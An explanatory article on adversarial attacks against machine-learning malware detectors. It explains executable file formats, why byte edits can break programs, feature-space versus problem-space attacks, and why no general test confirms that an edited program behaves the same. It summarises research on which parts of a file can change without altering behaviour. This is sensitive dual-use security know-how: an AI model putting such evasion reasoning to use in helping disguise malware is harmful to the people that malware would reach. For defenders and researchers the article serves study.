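# Why edits to malware files can break them, and why no general test can confirm that an edited program behaves the same

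## Program files, malware detectors and adversarial examples

Malware detectors are programs meant to distinguish harmful software from harmless software, and many now use machine learning. Small, well-chosen changes to an input can often cause a machine-learning model to misclassify it. Most early research on this weakness used photographs. Program files are harder to alter in this way than photographs, because the changed file still has to run and do what it did before.

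### From source code to a running program

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C. A processor cannot run this text directly, so a compiler translates it into machine instructions, which are short numeric codes for operations such as adding two numbers or jumping to another instruction. The manual for GCC, a widely used free compiler, divides the work into four stages. Preprocessing copies in the declarations that the program needs from elsewhere, such as the one for a printing function. Compilation proper turns the C text into assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions. Assembly converts that notation into machine instructions and stores them in an object file. Linking joins the object files, with any library code they need, into an executable file, which contains machine instructions and data that an operating system can load and run.

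Windows executable files use the Portable Executable (PE) format. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) divides a PE file into a header, a set of sections, and leftover data that Windows never loads into memory. The header describes the rest of the file, including the number of sections, where each one starts, how long it is, and the address of the first instruction to run. One section normally contains the code. Others contain data, such as the words "The sum is" in the adding program, icons, or a list of the Windows functions that the program uses. Debugging information is often in the leftover data at the end of the file.

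The loader, a component of the operating system, starts the program. Matt Pietrek's 2002 article on the format in MSDN Magazine, Microsoft's journal for programmers, describes the process. The loader reads the header, sets aside as much memory as the header specifies, and maps the sections into it. A section's position in memory can differ from its position in the file. In the Windows XP version of KERNEL32.DLL, a system library, the code section starts 1,024 bytes into the file but 4,096 bytes into the loaded copy. A program also may not load at the same memory address every time, so the format expresses many locations as distances from the address where the file loads. If a file loads at address 0x400000 and its code starts at 0x401000 (programmers write addresses in base 16), the file records the distance, 0x1000.

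The loader also connects the program to its libraries. It finds each library on the program's list, looks up the functions the program uses from it, and writes their addresses into a table that the file reserves for them. When the adding program calls a Windows function to print its answer, the call goes through that table. If a library is missing, the program doesn't start.

Finally, the loader passes control to the entry point, the address of the first instruction. According to Microsoft's linker documentation, the default entry point is a start-up routine from the C run-time library. That routine prepares the library and then calls the programmer's main function. The adding program prompts for its first number only after this call.

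Android apps come in a different form, a package called an APK that bundles code with images and other resources. The package also includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the app requests, among other things. Most of the code is bytecode, instructions that Android's runtime software either carries out itself or translates for the phone's processor.

### Malware and how detectors look for it

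The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, which collects official US definitions, defines malicious code as code "intended to perform an unauthorized function or process" that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. This definition depends on purpose and harm, which no field in a PE header records. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but a backup program also encrypts files, possibly with the same library functions. A detector therefore has to work from indirect evidence.

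Malware detectors have traditionally relied on signatures, which are patterns taken from malware that analysts have already examined. The detector compares each new file with a database of signatures. This works well for known malware but poorly for anything new, and many files are new. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of the applications were unique to one machine. It also reports that an expert may need around ten hours to work out what a single malicious file does. Machine learning is attractive because a model trained on many labelled files can classify a file that no analyst has seen.

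A static detector classifies a file without running it. It may use the raw bytes, readable text inside the file, values from the header, the list of imported functions, or the instructions recovered from the code section. A dynamic detector classifies a program by what it does when run. This usually happens in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which files the program opens, which settings it changes, and which servers it contacts.

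Dynamic detection runs a program and observes its behaviour. Behaviour is what makes a program malicious, but Raff and Nicholas explain why this method is less reliable than it looks. Malware can check for signs of a sandbox and behave differently when it finds them. Some malware acts only if a particular application is present, or depends on a server that has since gone offline. Even when malware does not try to evade detection, one run shows only one path through the program. A program with b yes-or-no branches can have up to 2^b paths, so twenty branches can give more than a million.

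Static detection is quicker and safer, but much of a file's content may be unreadable until the program runs. Packing, for example, stores the original program in compressed or encrypted form and restores it at launch. Legitimate developers also pack software, to shrink it or protect it from copying, so packing alone doesn't prove that a file is malicious. Packing is also less of a barrier to detection than many researchers had assumed. Raff and Nicholas cite a large study in which models still separated malicious from benign packed files, as long as the training data properly covered the packing tools. Commercial products tend to combine detection methods.

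### From a file to a score

A machine-learning model takes numbers as input, so a detector must first convert each file into a list of numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark that shows how this works for a static detector. The benchmark covers about 3.2 million files collected between September 2023 and December 2024, and its software converts each Windows file into 2,568 numbers. Some of these record how often each byte value occurs, the sizes of sections, or the contents of header fields. Others count text patterns such as web addresses, describe the file's digital signature, or record any of 88 kinds of error and warning that arise when software tries to parse the file.

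Joyce and colleagues then trained a model made up of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers. Training added trees in 500 rounds, with each new tree reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. The sum of the trees' outputs gives a score, and the detector flags any file whose score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files, the model caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set. That set holds 303,000 harmless files and as many malicious ones, so the model raised roughly 3,000 false alarms and missed roughly 16,700 malicious files. Many real deployments need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

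The benchmark is limited because its labels come from antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as harmless if none flags it in a later rescan. The 94.48% therefore measures agreement with other detectors' eventual results. Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first, and their models did much worse on those.

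The general terms used here come from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). The problem space, Z, is the set of real objects, which here are program files. A detector represents each file as a list of numbers, and the feature space, X, is the set of these lists. A feature mapping φ converts a file z into its list x = φ(z). The classifier uses only x to compute a score h_i(x) for each class i, such as "malicious" or "harmless", and assigns the file to the class with the highest score.

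Suppose a toy detector records only a file's length in kilobytes, its number of sections and its number of borrowed functions, and the adding program comes out as (48, 5, 30). A program that multiplies instead of adding could easily produce the same three numbers, so the list does not identify a single program. Other lists, such as (48, 0, 30), match no working Windows program, because a PE file needs at least one section to load.

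Some detectors don't use hand-chosen features. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, trained a neural network on the raw bytes of program files, treating each file as a sequence of up to about two million bytes. Later work, which *Bytes to Threats* (2026) reviews, has moved towards transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Pierazzi and colleagues also use the term "features" for the internal numbers that such networks compute from the bytes, even though nobody chose them.

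### Adversarial examples in images

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the idea at least to work on spam filters in 2004. It became a major research subject after 2013, when groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to construct such inputs. Szegedy's group, which worked on image classifiers, coined the name. In a typical example from Ling and colleagues, a slightly altered photograph of a Persian cat still looks like a cat to a person, but a model labels it a lionfish with 99.8% confidence.

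The method uses the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how much the model's error would change if that value rose slightly. Training a neural network uses gradients to adjust the model so that its error falls. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture so that the error rises. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, review several versions. In the simplest, the change r to a picture x with correct label y is

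r = ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss(x, y)),

where Loss measures the model's error and ε is a small number. Each pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction makes the error larger.

Such tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. For pictures close to a given one, a network's score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose a picture has 150,000 values, each from 0 to 255, and the weights average 0.001 in size. Changing one value by a single step moves the score by about 0.001, but changing every value by one step, each in the direction that worsens the score, moves it by about 150. A person is unlikely to notice the difference in the picture.

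Attackers need access to the model's internals to compute the gradient directly. Without that access, they can estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns, or build the altered picture against a substitute model and try it on the real one. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Defences have a poor record. In a single study, researchers broke 13 published defences.

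### The same attack on a program file

An attack on a picture is finished once the attacker has found the right numbers, because the numbers are the picture. With a program, an attacker might calculate 2,568 numbers that a detector would score as harmless and still have no file that produces them. Changing bytes in the original file can also stop it from running, whereas a photograph with changed pixels still opens.

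Researchers therefore distinguish feature-space attacks, which alter only the numbers, from problem-space attacks, which alter the real object. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger (2022) retrained Android malware detectors on feature-space attacks, but this gave little or no protection against attacks that changed actual apps. Even so, much of the research had altered only the numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years. About 40 dealt with malware, and many of those never produced a working file.

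Most research on real files concerns Windows programs and Android apps. Ling and colleagues describe Windows malware as the earliest and most studied kind, and cite 2020 figures from the antivirus company Kaspersky in which it made up over 90% of daily detections. Nearly nine-tenths of the files in the EMBER2024 collection are Windows programs, and Android apps are the next largest group at about 8%. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their methods on 170,000 Android apps.

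For either kind of file, the attacker wants a version that scores as harmless and still does what the original did. Someone who can query the detector can easily check the score, but checking behaviour is harder. A test run only shows what the altered program did on one occasion, with one input, on one machine, and saying that it behaves "the same" also requires a definition of sameness. The questions are then how hard it is to make such a file and how the attacker, or anyone else, could know that it works.

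## Why a changed byte is not like a changed pixel

A byte in a program file and a colour value in a digital picture are both whole numbers from 0 to 255. Some malware detectors therefore draw each byte as a dot, from black for 0 to white for 255, and pass the resulting picture to an image-recognition network. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) describes this as the simplest and most common way to turn a program into a picture. But when the file runs, the processor decodes bytes as instructions, and two numbers that look almost the same as shades of grey can stand for unrelated operations.

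### Similar shades, unrelated instructions

Colour values are ordered, so a pixel with a red value of 201 is very slightly brighter than one with 200, and a change of one step makes equally little difference anywhere in the picture. In *Bytes Are All You Need*, Horton, Mehta and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to classify pictures from the raw bytes of their files, with no information about what the bytes meant. The network learned a list of numbers to represent each of the 256 byte values, and for uncompressed files, neighbouring values ended up with closely related lists. Horton and colleagues had expected this, because changing a byte's value by one barely alters the picture.

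The pattern disappeared for JPEG files. JPEG compression stores a picture in codes of varying length that cross byte boundaries, so the meaning of one byte depends on the bytes around it. The network classified 77.33% of pictures correctly from uncompressed TIFF files but only 65.92% from JPEG files. So the contrast with programs holds for the decoded grid of pixels, which is what image classifiers normally receive and what attackers change, but it does not hold for the bytes of every image file.

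Program files resemble JPEGs in this respect. When Raff and colleagues designed their network for whole program files, they did not treat byte values as quantities, because that would imply that some values are closer to each other than others. In a program file, the same value may be part of an instruction, a letter in a message or a dot in an icon. Raff and colleagues also tried a network design that skips inputs at regular intervals, which other researchers had used on sound and translation, but it brought no improvement. They suspect that a network can easily fill in a skipped pixel from surrounding pixels, but not a skipped byte.

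Park, Khan and Yener (2019), in *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation*, give the example of two bytes, 137 and 200, which tell an x86 processor (the kind in most Windows computers) to copy the contents of one register, a small storage slot inside the processor, into another. If the second byte changes to 201, which is one step brighter as a pixel, the instruction copies a register onto itself, which achieves nothing. Ling and colleagues describe a 2019 attack that altered grey pictures of malware as though they were photographs. The changes destroyed the structure of the underlying files, so they could no longer run properly.

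A screen can also display any combination of pixel values, even if most look like static. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in image-recognition research, has 150,528 of these values. Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* that an attacker can give every pixel a different valid colour and still have a picture. Changing a byte in a program may turn a call that writes a file into one that reads a file, or crash the program by producing an instruction that does not exist.

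Very few strings of bytes are Windows programs. A Windows program file must begin with two fixed bytes, and four more fixed bytes must appear at a position that the header records. Random bytes would meet those two requirements less than once in 281 trillion (2^48) attempts. A file that met them would still need the rest of a header and some code that does something.

### Six bytes that return the number 5

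The six bytes B8 05 00 00 00 C3, written in base 16, form an x86 function that returns the number 5. The byte B8 means "put the number in the next four bytes into EAX", the register that holds a function's result. The number's least significant byte comes first, so 05 00 00 00 is 5. C3 then returns control to the code that called the function.

| Bytes | What the processor does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
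| B8 05 00 00 00 C3 | Puts 5 in EAX, returns | Returns 5 |
| B8 **06** 00 00 00 C3 | Puts 6 in EAX, returns | Returns 6 |
| B8 05 00 00 **01** C3 | Puts 16,777,221 in EAX, returns | Returns 16,777,221 |
| **B9** 05 00 00 00 C3 | Puts 5 in another register, returns | Returns whatever EAX already held |
| **B7** 05 00 00 00 C3 | Puts 5 in part of another register, then does two additions | No return, and possibly a crash |
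| B8 05 00 00 00 **90** | Puts 5 in EAX, then does nothing for one instruction | No return |
| B8 **00** 05 00 00 00 C3 | Puts 1,280 in EAX, then does an addition | No return |

Changing 05 to 06 is the edit most like changing a pixel, because adding one to the byte adds one to the result. Adding one to the last byte of the number adds 16,777,216.

Changing B8 to B9 puts the 5 in a different register. The function still returns, but the caller reads whatever number was already in EAX. That number might be 5 on some runs, and a tester who saw only those runs would notice nothing wrong. Changing B8 to B7 does more damage. B7 begins an instruction that takes one byte of data instead of four, so the processor treats the leftover zeros as the start of new instructions and reads C3 as part of the last one. One of these instructions writes to memory at whatever address is in EAX.

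Changing C3 to 90 removes the return. The byte 90 is an instruction to do nothing, so the processor goes on to execute whatever bytes follow the function. EAX contains the right answer at that moment, but the function doesn't return control to the caller in the normal way.

The last row keeps the original six bytes but inserts a 00 after B8, which shifts the other five along by one. The four bytes after B8 are now 00 05 00 00, which is 1,280. The remaining two bytes, 00 and C3, form an instruction that adds one register to another, so C3 no longer means "return".

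Every row of the table consists of valid instructions, so the altered byte does not trigger an invalid-instruction error. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) attribute the difficulty of altering program files to this dependence between neighbouring bytes.

A function can also break when its own bytes are unchanged. Suppose another part of the program calls the six-byte function with an instruction to continue 100 bytes further on. If someone deletes one byte in between, the function is only 99 bytes away, and the call lands on its second byte. The processor then decodes 05 00 00 00 C3 as a single instruction that adds 3,271,557,120 to EAX, and again there is no return instruction. By contrast, deleting one row of pixels from a photograph moves the rows below it up by one, and the picture remains recognisable.

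References by position appear throughout a program file, in the header, the code and sometimes the data. Raff and Nicholas observe that the order of the bytes therefore doesn't show how closely parts of a program are related. An instruction may be more closely connected to a distant one than to its neighbour. According to Raff and colleagues, functions can appear in almost any order as long as every address that refers to them changes to match. The linker sets those addresses when it builds the file, but anyone who moves code afterwards has to find and correct them all.

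### A valid file, a running program and the same behaviour

Ling and colleagues distinguish three increasingly strict requirements for an altered program file. The file must have a valid format, it must run, and it must still do what the original did.

A file has a valid format if its header, sections and other parts follow the rules for Windows program files, such as having at least one section. Software can check most of these rules without running the file. Raff and colleagues note that malware often ignores the written standard and exploits bugs instead, so in practice the loader's own checks matter more than the standard.

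A valid file may still fail to run, because the format determines where things go but puts few limits on what they contain. Ling and colleagues note that flipping a single bit in the data section usually leaves the format intact but is very likely to crash the program. The risk depends on what the bit belongs to. In the adding program from the previous section, one flipped bit in the words "The sum is" could change the message to "The sul is" without affecting the arithmetic. If the bit belonged to a stored address, the program would access the wrong place in memory and could well crash.

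Unchanged behaviour is the hardest demand to meet. The function that returns 6 is in a valid format and runs without error, but it is wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the path a program takes can depend on its input, so an edit has to work for every input the program may receive. For malware, Ling and colleagues describe the third demand as keeping the same maliciousness. An altered file that runs but no longer encrypts or steals anything is useless to an attacker. Ling and colleagues also report that, for most published attacks on real files, the claim to meet all three demands rests on only limited checking.

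Some bytes can still change without affecting what the program does. A program file contains material that neither the loader nor the processor uses, such as the date of creation, debugging information, and filler that makes each part start at a multiple of a fixed size. It may also contain code that the program never reaches. Some x86 instructions can also be encoded in more than one way. For example, the bytes 8B C1 do exactly what Park and colleagues' original pair does.

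Whether a particular byte is safe to change depends on the rest of the program. Changing the creation date has no effect on the adding program, but another program might read its own header and display the date, or calculate a checksum of its whole file and exit if the result has changed. In a photograph, small changes are safe in every pixel, so nobody needs to work out which ones can be altered.

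### From a list of numbers back to a file

These difficulties all concern edits to the file itself. A feature-space attack, which starts by altering the detector's list of features, adds another difficulty because someone must then find a program that matches the altered list. Images don't require this search because the pixel values are the picture. For this reason, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) treats the distinction between feature-space and problem-space attacks as irrelevant to computer vision.

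For programs, turning the list of features back into a file is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute this problem to the feature mapping φ, which converts files to lists and, for software, is typically neither invertible nor differentiable.

A mapping is invertible if each output comes from exactly one input, so that you can work backwards from output to input. Suppose a detector's features are the number of times each byte value occurs. The six-byte function contains three 00s and one each of 05, B8 and C3. Those bytes have 120 different orderings, all with the same counts. The original ordering returns 5, B8 00 05 00 00 C3 returns 1,280, and any ordering that begins with C3 returns immediately. The mapping from bytes to features is therefore not invertible, because you can't tell from the counts alone which ordering produced them.

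A mathematical function is differentiable if a small change in its input produces a predictable small change in its output, which makes a gradient possible. Byte counts change only in whole numbers, so a file can contain two or three 00s but nothing in between. Suppose the detector's score would improve with one fewer 00 and one more 90. Replacing any of the three 00s in the six-byte function with 90 would give the desired counts, but the function would then return 36,869, 9,437,189 or 2,415,919,109 instead of 5, depending on which 00 the editor replaced.

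A gradient attack can work even if the mapping from input to features is not invertible. Pierazzi and colleagues classify the mapping from a picture to an image-recognition network's internal numbers as not invertible too. But that mapping is differentiable, so the attacker can still follow the gradient back to the pixels. An attacker cannot use the gradient as directly against a detector that takes raw bytes. The network of Raff and colleagues, for example, starts by looking up each byte in a table of 256 entries. The gradient may point to a better value that lies between two entries and matches no byte.

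Attackers may not even know which features a malware detector uses. Ling and colleagues point out that nearly all image classifiers start from a grid of colour values, while designers of malware detectors choose their features in many different ways and need not publish them.

Recent papers still describe the problem this way. *REPLICANT* (2026) attributes it to feature extraction that loses information about the program. Researchers continue to work on feature lists partly because doing so takes fewer resources. According to *Phantomware* (2026), methods that alter only the numbers avoid both the restrictions on real files and the resource-intensive checks that a real file needs afterwards. They do so by leaving out the part of the task that makes programs different from pictures.

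### Four constraints and the side effects of meeting them

Pierazzi and colleagues set out what an attack on real objects has to achieve, in a form that covers pictures, sound, text and programs alike. They begin with the attack on a feature list. The attacker has a list x and wants the detector to assign it to a target class t, such as "harmless". Using the class scores h_i, they define

f_t(x) = max h_i(x) over all classes i other than t, minus h_t(x).

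This is the best competing class's lead over the target class. When it falls below zero, the classifier picks the target class. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes f_t(x + δ) as low as possible, subject to a set of rules Ω about which lists are allowed. For a picture, Ω may limit how far each value moves. For a program, it may allow certain counts to rise but not fall.

An attack on the real object has to satisfy four kinds of constraint, which Pierazzi and colleagues group under the symbol Γ:

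- **Available transformations** are the edits that the attacker is able to make. Pixel values must stay whole numbers between 0 and 255, for example, and someone without a program's source code may be able to add material but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics** refers to what must stay the same. For programs, Pierazzi and colleagues define this relative to a chosen set of tests.
- **Plausibility** means that the altered object still looks ordinary to a person who examines it. Software can rarely judge this. In one earlier study of altered source code, the researchers asked developers whether it looked as if a person had written it.
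- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the alteration survives routine cleaning before classification. Compressing a picture can wipe out small changes to its pixels, and program-analysis tools can strip out code that never runs.

The four constraints on files, Γ, are stricter than the rules about the numbers, Ω. A list of numbers can satisfy every rule in Ω even when no file with those numbers meets all four constraints in Γ. The acceptable files may also form separate groups, with no series of small acceptable changes leading from one group to another.

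To meet the constraints, an attacker usually has to change more than intended. For example, an attacker who adds a call to a library function must also supply valid inputs and list the library that contains it. Each of these additions can show up in the feature list. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features and write them as η. The edited file then has the features x + δ + η instead of the x + δ originally calculated.

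The toy detector from the previous section, which gave the adding program the list (48, 5, 30) for its kilobytes, sections and borrowed functions, shows how this can matter. Suppose that the detector calculates

score = 0.1 × length − 0.15 × functions − 0.2

and flags any file with a score above zero. The adding program scores 0.1, a false alarm. On paper, one more borrowed function solves the problem, since (48, 5, 31) scores −0.05. But the new function needs an entry in the file's tables, and suppose that this brings the length to 49 kilobytes. The real file is then (49, 5, 31), with η = (1, 0, 0). It scores 0.05, and the detector still flags it. Ling and colleagues describe the same outcome in general terms: a list may pass as harmless while the program that someone builds from it does not.

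Side effects can move the score in either direction, and they could just as easily have lowered the toy score further. The attacker usually can't calculate them beforehand, because the same addition can have different side effects in two different programs. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that if the attacker has already found the list with the best possible score under Ω, moving to a real file cannot improve that score.

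They also prove two results that explain why pictures are so much easier to attack. First, an attack on a real object can exist only if an attack on its feature list exists, so if no allowed list would pass as harmless, no file will either. Second, the reverse holds if, for every change δ that Ω allows, the attacker knows a series of edits that produces exactly x + δ and satisfies Γ. Pictures come close to meeting this strong condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Programs in general do not, though they may for some features.

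Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks from different fields on this basis. They reported no side effects for attacks on photographs, sound and text, but some for attacks on JavaScript and for two attacks on Android apps. One Windows attack also had none, because it left the program's own code and data unchanged. In other attacks on software, the attacker can seldom follow a gradient all the way to a working file, and so has to try edits on the real program, measure the new score and continue from there.

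### Why the size of a change matters for pictures but not for programs

Research on pictures usually limits the size of the change. One common rule is that no colour value may change by more than a small amount ε. Another limits the total distance between the original and edited pictures, calculated from the squares of the individual changes. In the comparison by Pierazzi and colleagues, one such limit covers two of the four constraints, because it keeps a picture of a cat from becoming a picture of something else and keeps the change from being visible.

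Both purposes depend on somebody looking at the picture. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent email that carries a bank's logo. A spam filter might recognise the logo and notice that the sender is not the bank. The sender therefore needs to change the logo enough that the filter misses it, but so little that the reader still trusts it. Victims of malware do not read its bytes, so the file is as useful to the attacker with ten thousand bytes changed as with ten, provided that it still works.

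Distance is also a poor guide to whether an edited file still works. The two bytes in Park and colleagues' example are 89 C8 in base 16. Changing them to 89 C9 is the smallest possible step, a distance of 1, but it alters what the instruction does, while changing them to 8B C1, a distance of about 7.3, does not. Whole files can be much further apart and still behave the same. Compiling the same source code twice with different settings may produce two files that differ over long stretches of bytes but give the same answers. *AsmRAG* (2026) notes that a malware variant can likewise move a long way from the original in the feature space while its logic stays the same.

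Pierazzi and colleagues found that limits on the size of an edit can make a detector look safer than it is. They tested a hardened Android detector that spreads its decision over many features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. Their attack changed over 50 features on average, but the finished apps were close in size and similar measurements to apps altered to evade the ordinary detector, so the extra changes added almost no difficulty for the attacker. An earlier study by other researchers had capped changes at 20 features. Under that cap, the hardened detector would probably have seemed nearly secure, but Pierazzi and colleagues set no such cap and evaded it.

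The choice of limit also affects how defenders train their detectors. *REPLICANT* describes adversarial training as repeatedly finding the most damaging change within a permitted set and adjusting the detector to withstand it. For pictures, the permitted set is usually everything within a fixed distance, which is the same for every picture. For Windows programs, *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) replaces the distance with a set of separate edits that depends on the file, and each edit must leave the file valid, able to run and still malicious. If a detector is trained only on small changes to its feature list, its training includes many lists that no program could produce and leaves out programs that lie further away. This may partly explain why Berger's retrained Android detectors gained so little protection against altered apps. According to Gimenez and colleagues,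 most methods with a mathematical guarantee have the same weakness, because the guarantee covers only small changes.

The size of an edit still matters somewhat in practice. A file that grows to many times its original length may attract attention, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that every altered feature can create an unusual pattern for other software to detect. Each further edit is also another chance to break the program. An attacker therefore has reasons to make fewer changes, but there is no limit like ε beyond which the changes defeat their own purpose. Such a limit would have to separate the files that still behave like the original from those that do not, and no count of altered bytes or features does this.

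## What it means for two programs to behave the same

If a flipped bit makes the adding program print "The sul is 7" instead of "The sum is 7", the program still behaves the same if only the answer matters, but not if every letter of the output must match. An edited malware file can also behave the same under one definition and differently under another, so a claim that an attack preserves behaviour means little unless the researchers say which definition they used.

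### Outputs, actions and purposes

The simplest definition compares outputs. *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* (Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) calls two programs functionally equivalent if P₁(x) = P₂(x) for every input x. But some programs never stop on some inputs, so there is no output to compare. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates full equivalence from partial equivalence. Two versions of a program are fully equivalent if they stop on the same inputs and give the same outputs. For partial equivalence, they only have to agree on inputs for which the old version stops.

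A still looser rule compares outputs only when both versions stop. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022), which cites a list of six definitions, describes this one as the most common. Under this rule, a program that never stops is equivalent to every other program. One edit could turn the adding program into an endless loop, and another could turn the loop into a program that multiplies. Both edits would pass, although the adding and multiplying programs are not equivalent.

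Comparing final outputs also misses what a program does along the way. One version of the adding program might save every sum to a log file, and a web server may run for months without producing a final output at all. The alternative is to compare sequences of observable actions. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, did this to prove that a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Leroy counts a program's input and output operations, in order, and whether it ends, runs forever or goes wrong, for example by dividing by zero, but not internal details such as which register holds a number. Leroy's strictest definition requires both programs to have the same set of possible behaviours. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a similar idea, observational equivalence, in which replacing one program with the other inside any larger program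 makes no observable difference.

*AsmRAG* defines a valid malware variant by the sequences of actions it can produce. The variant must have a match for every sequence that the original can produce, but it may also produce new ones. Leroy shows that this kind of one-way match rules out new sequences if the altered program is deterministic, meaning that the same circumstances always lead to the same behaviour.

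Compiler researchers often make an exception for crashes. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a compiler may delete the division, and the new version no longer crashes. *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* (2026) permits such changes as long as the observable actions before the crash stay the same.

Any of these comparisons can cover every possible input or only the inputs that will occur. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, define equivalence relative to a chosen set of inputs. In their example, a function in a small program makes ten checks and halts if any value is wrong. Their software deleted five of the checks. The program always supplies the right values, so it behaves as before, but the function would now accept some wrong values if it received them.

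Another approach is to check only whether the program still meets some requirement. In Leroy's example, a program must print a prime number. If the original prints 7 and the new version prints 11, both meet the requirement. Charalambous and colleagues compare only the part of the result that the rest of the program uses. In their example, a function should shrink a box's width and height by 2 units each but reduces only the width, so a 10-by-6 box becomes 8 by 6. The corrected version returns 8 by 4, but code that reads only the width gets 8 from both. Malware's harmful effect is also a requirement of this kind, and an edit can preserve it while changing much else.

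| What must stay the same | A change to the adding program that is still allowed |
|---|---|
| All observable actions, on every input | It keeps the total in a different register |
| The final output, on every input | It also saves the sum to a log file |
| The final output, on inputs that will occur | It gets sums above a billion wrong, but nobody enters such numbers |
| The final output, in a fixed set of tests | It gets a pair of numbers wrong that no test includes |
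| One required effect | It prints "The sul is" before the right sum |

If two programs take the same observable actions on every input, they also give the same final outputs on every input, and therefore on the inputs that will occur. This means they pass any test that compares their outputs on those inputs. None of these implications holds in reverse. Some tests don't fit into this chain of implications because they compare the exact instructions that ran or use inputs that will never occur.

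An edited program keeps a required effect if the effect consists of observable actions and all of those actions stay the same. Producing the same final output doesn't guarantee that the effect is kept, since a backup program can print "Done" without having copied anything. Keeping the effect also doesn't guarantee any other kind of sameness in the table.

### Agreement on a chosen set of tests

Pierazzi and colleagues define sameness through tests because no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. They write z for the original file, z′ for the edited one and Υ for a set of automated tests. The two files are equivalent with respect to Υ if

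⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦z′⟧^τ for every test τ in Υ,

where ⟦z⟧^τ stands for what z does during test τ. A typical test runs both programs on the same input and checks that the outputs match. A stricter one might also require the same sequence of instructions. If every test has a time limit, a computer can always finish the comparison.

Equivalence with respect to a set of tests ignores any input that isn't tested. Suppose the tests for the adding program are 0 + 0 and 2 + 2. A program that multiplies the two numbers also gives 0 and 4, so the two programs are equivalent with respect to these tests. A third test, 1 + 1, would distinguish them, because adding gives 2 and multiplying gives 1. Testing every input is rarely practical, even for a program this small. If each number takes up 32 bits, there are 2^64 possible pairs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to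 try them all.

The result also depends on the choice of tests. Removing a test can only make equivalence easier to achieve, and with no tests, every program is equivalent to every other. Two studies that both report unchanged behaviour may therefore have established quite different things. A failed test is more conclusive, because a single difference in output on the same input proves that two deterministic programs do not agree on every input.

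Ling and colleagues consider it almost impossible to prove that altered malware still runs and does the same harm, because malware and the systems it runs on are so complex. They instead accept a sandbox comparison in which the altered file must run properly and its recorded activity must be "basically consistent" with the original's. That wording does not specify how large a difference is acceptable.

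### Self-checks, dates and slow programs

Suppose the adding program checks its own file and exits if anything in it has changed, even the creation date. Changing that date leaves the instructions identical, but the edited program exits without adding anything. It fails every definition in the table if the tests reach the check. Tests could easily miss a check that runs only when the user saves a file.

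Charalambous and colleagues treat responses from outside the program as part of its input, so that both versions receive the same ones. If this program's own file counted as something outside, both versions would be given the same bytes and would appear equivalent, even though in reality each reads a different file. A program's own file therefore has to count as part of the program.

Treating outside information as input works well for a program that depends on the date. Suppose the adding program prints "Happy New Year" on 1 January, and an edit removes the greeting. If the two numbers were the only input, even the original would not be equivalent to itself, since 3 and 4 produce different output on different days. With the date as a third input, the two versions differ on 1 January and match on all other days. If everyone stops using the program before the next 1 January, the versions are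 equivalent on every input that will occur. If the only requirement is a correct sum, the edit preserves it on every date.

Tests run in June would not reveal the missing greeting. A tester could set the computer's clock to 1 January, but would first have to think of that date. Ten years contain about 3,650 dates, few enough to try them all. If a program acted only in one particular second of those ten years, the tester would have about 316 million seconds to try.

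Leroy's list of observable behaviours does not include running time, so making a program ten times slower does not change its behaviour by that definition. A test with a time limit may still show a difference. If the original takes 30 seconds and the edited version takes five minutes, a two-minute recording captures a result only from the original. The tester can't tell from the recording whether the edited program is slow or will never finish.

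Slowness can also change what a program does. A server may close a connection after a long silence, and the program then receives an error instead of data. Whether a slower program still produces a required effect depends on whether the requirement includes a deadline. A backup that takes 20 hours instead of two still copies every file, but it finishes too late for an office that needs it done overnight.

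### Why two recordings of the same program can differ

*Execution replay and debugging* distinguishes external non-determinism, where repeated runs on the same input give different results, from internal non-determinism, where the results are the same but the program reaches them differently. A program that rolls a die is externally non-deterministic. A program that splits a long sum between two threads (parts that run side by side) may be only internally non-deterministic, because the total is the same whichever thread finishes first. A test that compares only the totals would miss this difference in order, which a test that compares every step would detect.

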